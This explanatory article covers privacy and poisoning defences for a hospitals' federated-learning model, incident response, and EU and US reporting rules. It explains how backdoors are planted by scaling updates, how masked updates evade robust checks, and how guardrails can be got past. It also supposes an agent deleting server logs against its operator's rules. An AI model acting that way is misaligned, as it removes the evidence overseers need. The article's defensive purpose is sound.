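Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no single update. Suppose participants A, B and C hold the numbers 5, 3 and 4. Each pair agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server doesn't know. One member adds the mask to its number and the other subtracts it. Here the mask is 2 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 4 for B and C.

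| Participant | Number | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +2 and +3 | 10 |
| B | 3 | −2 and +4 | 5 |
| C | 4 | −3 and −4 | −3 |

The server adds the masked updates 10, 5 and −3 and gets 12, which is also the sum of the original updates 5, 3 and 4, because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

Masks this small would leak information, since a large total would suggest a large secret. Real systems pick each mask at random from a fixed range and wrap numbers around when they pass the end, like a clock. If the numbers wrap at 1,000, C's −3 becomes 997. With random masks, every value from 0 to 999 is equally likely, whatever C's number is. The participants need a separate mask for every parameter, so each pair agrees on one short secret key and generates all its masks from that.

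If C loses its connection after the masks are set, the server gets 10 + 5 = 15 instead of 8, because the masks of 3 and 4 no longer cancel. In a protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, participants give each other pieces of their keys beforehand. If enough of them remain connected, they can help the server rebuild the missing masks. On its own, this would let a dishonest server pretend that C had dropped out, rebuild the masks and use them to turn C's −3 back into 4. Each participant therefore also adds a private mask. For any one participant, the others help remove either the shared masks or the private one, but never both.

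Secure aggregation makes gradient inversion harder because the sum behaves like the gradient of one large batch. If twenty hospitals each sent a gradient from 50 scans, the sum would be like the gradient of a batch of 1,000. With batches of about that size, the honest server in Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's tests recovered less than 1 per cent of the photographs.

The sum can still reveal individual updates. If A and B share their numbers, they can subtract their combined 8 from the sum and learn that C's number is 4. In a project with only two participants, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. A dishonest server can also send each participant a differently altered model to separate their contributions within the sum, as in LOKI, an attack that Guo and colleagues describe. The hospitals can detect this by comparing hashes of the models they received.

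### What the server can no longer check

If C sends 500 instead of 4, masking changes it to 493, and the server receives 10, 5 and 493. The average rises from 4 to about 169. But 493 is no more suspicious than 997, the value the server would have received from an honest C, because both look random.

The robust rules all fail on masked updates because their results depend on the masks. For example, the median of the masked values 10, 5 and 997 is 10, but different masks could give a different median. The distances that Krum compares are meaningless for the same reason. Limiting the size of each update doesn't help either if participants have to apply the limit themselves, since an attacker can skip that step.

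The server can still examine the total. A sum of 508 is far too large for three honest participants, so the server could discard the round, but it wouldn't know whom to exclude. C could do the same in every round and stop the project from making progress.

Checking the total also fails against model replacement, in which an attacker multiplies its update by 20 to plant a backdoor. The multiplied update would stand out on its own, but after the server divides the sum by 20, the result looks like an ordinary update.

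### Four ways to check hidden updates

In one approach, each participant proves that its update lies within agreed bounds without revealing it. It first sends a commitment, a kind of sealed envelope that fixes the update, and then a cryptographic proof about the contents. With a bound of 10, C could prove that 4 is acceptable but could not produce a valid proof for 500. If no update may be longer than $\beta$, one dishonest participant among $n$ can change the average by at most

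$$\frac{2\beta}{n}$$

compared with sending an honest update. For twenty hospitals, that is a tenth of the bound. An attacker can use this allowance in every round, though, and small shifts like those in *A Little Is Enough* stay well inside it. So does an update trained on false labels.

Another approach uses two servers run by different organisations. Each participant splits its number into two random parts and sends one to each server. A might split 5 into 12 and −7, B might split 3 into −6 and 9, and C might split 4 into 20 and −16. The first server's parts add up to 26 and the second's to −14, which together make 12. Neither server can work out a participant's number from the part it holds. The servers can also exchange further masked messages to calculate distances or medians and apply a robust rule. If the two operators pool their parts, they can read every update.

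Trusted hardware is simpler to use. The server decrypts the updates only inside a protected part of a processor that its administrators cannot read, and the program running there can apply any rule to check them. Participants check a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the program. But they have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such processors.

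The hospitals could also run secure aggregation in small groups. With five groups of four, the server sees five sums and takes their median, much as in bucketing, so three attackers in different groups would control the result. One company manages the computers of five hospitals, so those five should be in as few groups as possible. In two groups they could spoil only two sums, but a random draw might spread them across all five groups.

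Small groups give less privacy because each sum combines four updates instead of twenty, and three hospitals in a group can together work out the fourth's update. Changing the groups every round adds another leak. If the hospitals' updates stayed roughly the same from round to round, the server could calculate each hospital's update from the sums of as few as five rounds.

| Method | Whom participants must trust | Main cost | What it still misses |
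|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs of bounds | The cryptography | Heavy computation for models with many parameters | Small harmful updates, false labels |
| Two servers | At least one of the two operators | A second operator and many messages between servers | Whatever the chosen rule misses |
| Trusted hardware | The manufacturer | Special processors and prompt security updates | Whatever the rule misses; a hardware flaw exposes all updates |
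| Small groups | Most members of the group | Little extra computation, but less privacy | Attackers spread over most groups; which member of a group is to blame |

Two servers or trusted hardware suit the twenty hospitals best, because both allow the rule that performed best in their trial. A health authority or university could run the second server. A phone company would find it harder to run Krum this way because it would have far more pairs of updates to compare, so groups or proofs of bounds would suit it better.

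In a post on data problems in federated learning, NIST named FLTrust and EIFFeL, a method for checking hidden updates, as defences that researchers were adapting for privacy-preserving systems. It said practical software libraries did not yet include much of this work, but expected that to change within a few years.

### Adding noise as well

Secure aggregation doesn't limit what the total or the finished model reveals. For that, the hospitals need differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit any one person's influence on the result. Zhu and colleagues tested how much noise it takes to stop their attack on a model that sorts photographs into 100 categories:

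| Variance of the noise | Accuracy | Did it stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | No |
| 0.0001 | 75.6% | No |
| 0.001 | 73.3% | No |
| 0.01 | 45.3% | Yes |

They did not calculate a differential privacy guarantee for these amounts, so the table shows only what it took to defeat one attack.

Noise also makes malicious updates harder to detect. In the example with ten participants, the honest updates had an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so an attacker who stayed within 1.5 standard deviations could go no lower than 0.7. If every participant adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard deviation of the honest updates rises to about 1.02. An attacker can then send −0.53, which has the opposite sign to the honest average, and still be within 1.5 standard deviations.

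Some robust rules also remove less of the noise than averaging does. Averaging ten updates reduces the noise's standard deviation from 1.0 to 0.32, and taking the median reduces it to 0.37. Krum keeps a single update, which retains nearly all its noise in a model with many parameters.

Letting the server see individual updates requires more noise. With secure aggregation, each of the twenty hospitals can add a small share of the noise, because the server sees only the total. Without secure aggregation, each hospital must add the full amount to its update, so the averaged model contains $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, times as much noise for the same protection against the server. This calculation assumes that all twenty hospitals add their share, which a dishonest one might not do.

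In 2021 Guerraoui and colleagues concluded that simply combining privacy noise with the standard robust rules is impractical for large models, because the guarantees get worse as the number of parameters grows. In 2023 Allouah and colleagues designed a better rule, but also proved that any method that withstands malicious participants and guarantees differential privacy has a minimum error, which rises with the share of attackers and the strength of the privacy guarantee. More data per participant reduces the part of the error that comes from privacy, so hospitals with thousands of scans are better placed than phones with a few hundred messages.

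### Official advice on federated learning

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) examined both risks in a joint report on federated learning (AEPD and EDPS, 2025). They warn organisations not to assume that updates are anonymous. They say that reconstructing data from updates is difficult and in most cases may not be possible, but that whoever is responsible for the data should assess the risk at the start of each project. The safeguards they list include encryption, secure aggregation, trusted hardware and differential privacy.

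The report's discussion of integrity also covers poisoned data and manipulated updates. The two authorities say that checking each participant's update for statistical anomalies can usually mitigate data poisoning. This seems optimistic, because small malicious updates blend in well with honest ones. The authorities also suggest adding a participant's update to the model and testing whether the model improves.

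Both of these checks require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. The report recommends the two kinds of safeguard in separate sections and does not mention that they conflict. A hospital that followed both recommendations literally would have no individual updates to run its anomaly detector on. The report describes the technology and is not a statement of EDPS policy.

In December 2023, NIST and the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit began a joint series of posts, mainly about privacy. In the series, NIST explains that federated learning alone doesn't fully protect privacy during training, and that many defences work by keeping individual updates from the organisation that combines them. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) covers what the finished model can reveal.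 The later post that mentions FLTrust and EIFFeL covers poisoning, and goes further than the European report by discussing how to defend against it without direct access to the data.

Regulators' views of the privacy risk can decide whether a project continues. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. In 2023, Sweden's privacy authority concluded that one provider might be able to reconstruct sensitive information about the other's patients from the model weights, and the providers did not extend the project. Secure aggregation would not have addressed that concern, because with only two participants, each can subtract its own update from the total to recover the other's. The providers would have needed to add more partners or privacy noise.

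## Assigning responsibility, keeping evidence and reporting incidents

The defences against all four attacks can fail, and two teams can each assume that the other is watching for failures. Before using the model to rank patients, the twenty hospitals should agree who looks for each attack and who can take the model out of use.

### An owner for each attack

The hospitals control the scans and the software company controls the server, so no single organisation can be responsible for handling every attack. In the arrangement below, each hospital has a data manager, a security manager and a clinical safety lead, who is a senior doctor. The hospitals jointly appoint a privacy officer and a safety director for the whole project.

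| Attack | Owner | Test | Evidence to keep | Who can stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data manager of the hospital that accepted the data | Radiologists relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels | Source of each scan, original labels, results of the relabelling | That hospital's clinical safety lead |
| Dataset tampering | Security manager of the hospital that stores the data | Comparison with hashes held at other hospitals, before every round | Access logs, old and new labels, a copy of the archive as found | That hospital's clinical safety lead |
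| Model inversion | The project's privacy officer | Inversion and membership inference attacks on each version before release | Settings and results of each attack, query logs, a list of everyone who has the parameters | The project's safety director |
| Byzantine attack | The software company's head of server security | Trials in which each hospital plays the attacker | Every round's model and updates, the aggregation rule and its settings | The project's safety director |

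The owners don't have the authority to stop deployment because they may have reasons not to use it. A data manager who accepted a clinic's false labels would have to admit a mistake, and the software company may lose money while the model is out of use. The people in the last column are responsible for patients and should be able to stop deployment without proof. They also need deputies because attacks and software faults can happen at night.

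A clinical safety lead can protect only her own hospital's patients. False labels at one hospital affect the joint model, which the other nineteen also use, so she has to tell the safety director whenever she stops its use at her hospital. The director then decides whether the other hospitals should stop using it too.

### What to keep, and who may read it

Model updates take little space to store. The digit-recognition network described earlier has 1,663,370 parameters of four bytes each, so one update takes up about 6.7 megabytes. Twenty hospitals would produce 133 megabytes per round and 133 gigabytes in 1,000 rounds. A model ten times as large would need 1.3 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.

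Privacy is the harder problem, because updates can reveal scans. If the project uses two servers, each operator can keep its own half of every update, and neither half reveals anything by itself. The operators would combine the halves only if the safety director and the privacy officer both agreed.

A project that uses masks can keep the masked numbers instead. In the earlier example, masking turned participant C's 500 into 493. A and B know the masks they share with C, which are 3 and 4, so they can later show that C's original number was 493 + 3 + 4 = 500. To stop them from lying about the masks, each pair should submit a hash of its shared key before the round.

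More than 400 people discussed similar problems at a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. According to MeriTalk, they saw a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. ExecutiveGov reports that suppliers may hold the technical records an investigator needs. Participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, a duty to notify customers of incidents, and commitments on evidence. The hospitals' contract should state how long the software company keeps its server logs and how quickly it must hand them over.

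Participants also warned that AI incidents can be hard to reproduce because a system may give different outputs under similar conditions. This is less of a problem for the hospitals' model, since a fixed version always gives the same scan the same score. Training is harder to repeat because the software puts scans into batches at random. The software should save the number that starts its random sequence so that investigators can rerun a training round.

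### When a security failure harms patients

Suppose a security manager discovers that an intruder has changed labels in the archive. She blocks the account, restores the labels from a copy and closes the case. The archive is now correct, but the joint model was already trained on the false labels and is still ranking patients.

The security manager should therefore contact the clinical safety lead as soon as she suspects that false data reached training, and tell her:

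- which versions of the model trained on the affected data;
- when those versions were in use;
- which kinds of scan they are most likely to rank wrongly;
- what the security team doesn't yet know, including whether the intruder still has access.

The clinical safety lead uses the first three to decide whether to withdraw the model and to find patients whose treatment may have started late. The security team continues its investigation, and the person named in the incident record remains responsible for both the clinical and the security work.

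Model inversion needs a different handover, to the privacy officer. If someone reconstructs features of a patient's scan, the model may still rank patients correctly, in which case withdrawing it from the radiologists would only delay care. The officer should cut off the attacker's access and find out whether the patient can be identified. If so, the hospital should contact the patient.

Information also has to travel from doctors to the security team, because doctors may be the first to notice an attack.

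### An incident with an unknown cause

One of the large hospitals has about 40 urgent scans a week. The model normally ranks about two of them (5 per cent) too low. Radiologists find these because they read every scan within four hours, whatever its rank. Last week they found seven such scans. One of the seven patients, who had a small bleed, waited more than three hours and got worse. No other hospital has reported a problem.

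If the true miss rate were still 5 per cent, seven or more misses would happen by chance in about one week in 290. Four large hospitals that each check once a week would get about seven false alarms between them in ten years, few enough to investigate every one.

An update to the scanner could have changed how the images look. A member of staff could have mislabelled old scans by mistake, or an intruder could have done it on purpose. Another hospital could have sent a harmful update. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article about AI agents, argues that different causes may require different investigations. But the first few hours can be the same for all of them:

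1. **Monday, 9 a.m.** The clinical safety lead records the cause as "unknown" and tells the security manager and the safety director. She cuts the time limit for reading low-ranked scans from four hours to one and calls in another radiologist.
2. **9.30 a.m.** The safety director halts training, because another round could make the fault worse. The other hospitals keep using the model but also adopt the one-hour limit.
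3. **10 a.m.** The security manager copies the archive, the access logs, the scanner's settings and recent versions of the model before anyone corrects anything.
4. **Noon.** Engineers run last month's version of the model on the seven scans and compare the archive with its hashes.

The clinical safety lead doesn't switch the model off at 9 a.m. because all 40 urgent patients a week would then wait their turn, instead of seven. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to prepare a decision tree for containment, which should show what they can isolate without breaking the service and the consequences of doing nothing. In the hospital's tree, the first choice would be to go back to an earlier version of the model, if that version passes a test.

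The results at noon narrow down the causes:

| Last month's version | Archive hashes | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Also misses the scans | Match | The scanner's software and settings, or someone altering new images |
| Ranks them correctly | Don't match | The access log for the archive |
| Ranks them correctly | Match | New data from outside clinics, and updates from other hospitals |

(If the old version misses the scans and the hashes don't match, the hospital may have two problems and should follow both lines.)

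Last month's version of the model ranks all seven scans as urgent, so the hospital goes back to it. The hashes don't match. Three weeks earlier, at 2 a.m., someone using one radiologist's account had changed the labels on 200 scans with small bleeds from "urgent" to "not urgent". The hospital's scanner gives its images a distinctive look, which could explain why the joint model fails mainly there.

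The radiologist says she was asleep. Someone may have stolen her password, or a program she had set up to tidy old labels overnight may have gone wrong. On Friday of the following week, the company that manages the hospital's network finds that the session came from an unfamiliar address, and the hospital learns that it was an attack.

If the hospital had waited those eleven days before acting, the model would probably have ranked about eight extra urgent patients too low, or five a week. The attacker could have changed more labels, and old logs might have been overwritten. Acting early required some overtime and a pause in training, which would have been justified even if the tidying program had caused the problem.

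### Which EU reporting duties may apply

If the hospital is in the EU, most of its deadlines pass before it knows the cause.

| Law | What must be reported | Who reports | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, the cybersecurity directive | A significant incident affecting data or services | The hospital, if national law covers it | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that | Yes, through national laws due by 17 October 2024 |
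| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A security breach that destroys, alters or exposes personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The hospital | 72 hours to the authority; patients without undue delay if the risk to them is high | Yes, since 25 May 2018 |
| Medical Device Regulation | A serious incident involving a device | The manufacturer | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat | Yes, since 26 May 2021 |
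| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | The provider | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules start |

Lawyers could argue about whether the hospital became "aware" of the incident at 9 a.m. on Monday or when it found the changed labels, but counting from 9 a.m. avoids the argument. The early warning under NIS2 is then due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and the fuller notification and the GDPR report by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the software company is the manufacturer and learns about the patient on Monday, its ten days end on Thursday of the following week, the day before the hospital learns that it was attacked.

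None of these laws requires the hospital or the manufacturer to establish intent before reporting an incident. In its early warning under NIS2, the hospital has to state, where applicable, whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. It can identify the attack later, in its final report. The GDPR covers "accidental or unlawful" alteration and lets an organisation supply information in stages. A manufacturer has to report once it is reasonably possible that the device caused the harm.

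The cause affects which laws apply. If a scanner update had been the cause, with no breach of security, there would probably have been no GDPR breach to report, but the device report would still have been due. A biased model that no one attacked would be a similar case.

The hospitals' model is probably a medical device, because it helps doctors decide whom to treat first. The AI Act is therefore more likely to apply to it from 2 August 2028. For such devices, Article 73 will require reports only of breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, since medical device law already covers harm to health.

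Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of many digital products to give an early warning of severe security incidents within 24 hours. The Act exempts medical devices but could cover server software that the company sells separately. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline for reporting breaches to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so a hospital should check whether that proposal has become law.

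### How US guidance divides incidents

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's main guide to incident response, is for cybersecurity teams. In slides for the May workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) explained that the guide covers AI systems as the victim or target of an incident. The guide therefore offers little help to a hospital whose model fails without an attack.

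At the workshop, NIST proposed starting with two separate pieces of work. One would update the cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI, and the other would cover misuse and malfunction, with a focus on harm, "particularly to national security and public safety". NIST's examples of malfunction include operational failures in high-stakes settings such as critical infrastructure. The hospital's missed scans might fit that description, although they have little to do with national security.

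NIST published its report on the workshop, IR 8621, in November 2026. The report keeps this division in Part A and the possible Part B and, according to MeriTalk, sets no deadlines for either. It also outlines planned work on what logs organisations should keep about AI systems and how they should share incident information.

The division makes sense for advice on repairs, since a faulty scanner needs recalibrating and an intrusion calls for new passwords. It works less well as the first question on a form, because the hospital couldn't have said on Monday morning which part applied to it, and by that afternoon it needed both. NIST could solve this by starting both parts with a shared stage that covers protecting people, preserving evidence and recording the cause as unknown.

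Other definitions are easier to use at the start. According to SecurityWeek, a CISA exercise defined an AI security incident as a threat to confidentiality, integrity or availability that disrupts the system enough to require intervention. The hospital could have applied that definition once it found the changed labels, without knowing who changed them. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, uses "AI incident" for both unintentional failures, such as data drift and user error, and intentional ones, such as poisoning and membership inference. An organisation can then start a report before it knows the cause, but someone still has to sort the cases later to learn anything from them.

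The October 2026 definition of a "control incident", in which an AI agent causes the trouble, is harder to apply early on. It excludes anything an agent does at the direction of "any adversarial source", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Suppose the hospitals use an agent to install new versions of the model. A supplier has planted a backdoor in it, and when a file has a certain name, the agent deletes the server's logs. Under the definition this isn't a control incident, because an adversary directed the action. If the agent had deleted the same logs by itself to free up space, against its operator's rules, it could have been one. The hospitals would see the same empty folder in both cases, and finding the backdoor might take weeks, if they found it at all. They should treat the event as both kinds of incident until they know. (The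 scan-ranking model can't cause a control incident, since it only gives scores and isn't an agent.)

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* calls this exclusion a blind spot for organisations that an agent may harm. Its author is an executive at a security company with an interest in the subject, but the objection is fair because a victim needs the same early warning whether or not the agent had a backdoor. The article also says that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach involving one of its agents. A hospital that relies on a supplier's agent should put a deadline for breach notices in its contract.

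### Why one approval isn't enough

In June 2026 NIST argued that organisations should stop treating AI security as "one and done" and should keep looking for weaknesses after a system goes into use. It based this argument on a proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of its taxonomy of attacks.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers systems built on language models, such as chatbots, with a fixed set of guardrails that block forbidden prompts. He first assumes that prompts can be of any length, which makes the number of forbidden prompts infinite. He then adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. The proof works by contradiction:

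1. Choose a large number $n$. For a forbidden prompt $x$, consider the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Suppose the guardrails include a checker that can prove the statement for some of these prompts. Write a program that goes through all prompts and all proofs and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
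3. This program needs some fixed code plus about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down $n$. If $n$ is a million and the fixed code takes 10,000 bits, the program has about 10,020 bits.
4. The program has therefore output a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer could output. This is impossible, so the checker can't prove the statement for any prompt.

Vassilev concludes that some prompts will get past any fixed set of guardrails, but this doesn't seem to follow from these steps alone. They show that a checker can't prove certain facts about the length of programs, but a filter can block a prompt without proving them. For example, a filter that refused every prompt would be impractical, but it would let no attack through. A second version of the proof, for real systems with a maximum prompt length, has the same gap.

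The practical advice has better support. Vassilev points out that people can phrase a harmful request in a practically unlimited number of ways, and cites tests in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. Vassilev aims to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

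This means that after the hospital's chatbot goes into use, someone should keep trying to prompt it into breaking its rules, including the one against recommending doses. The proof doesn't cover poisoned training data or the scan-ranking model, which receives images instead of prompts. That model also needs repeated checks, because it changes in every round of training.

The hospitals should therefore approve a particular version of the model, identified by its hash, rather than the project as a whole. Each new version needs the tests in the responsibility table before the hospitals use it to rank patients. They should also hold a review after any change of scanner software, supplier or aggregation rule, and after a week with seven missed scans. If training runs daily, testing every round would take too long, but the hospitals could release a tested version once a month.
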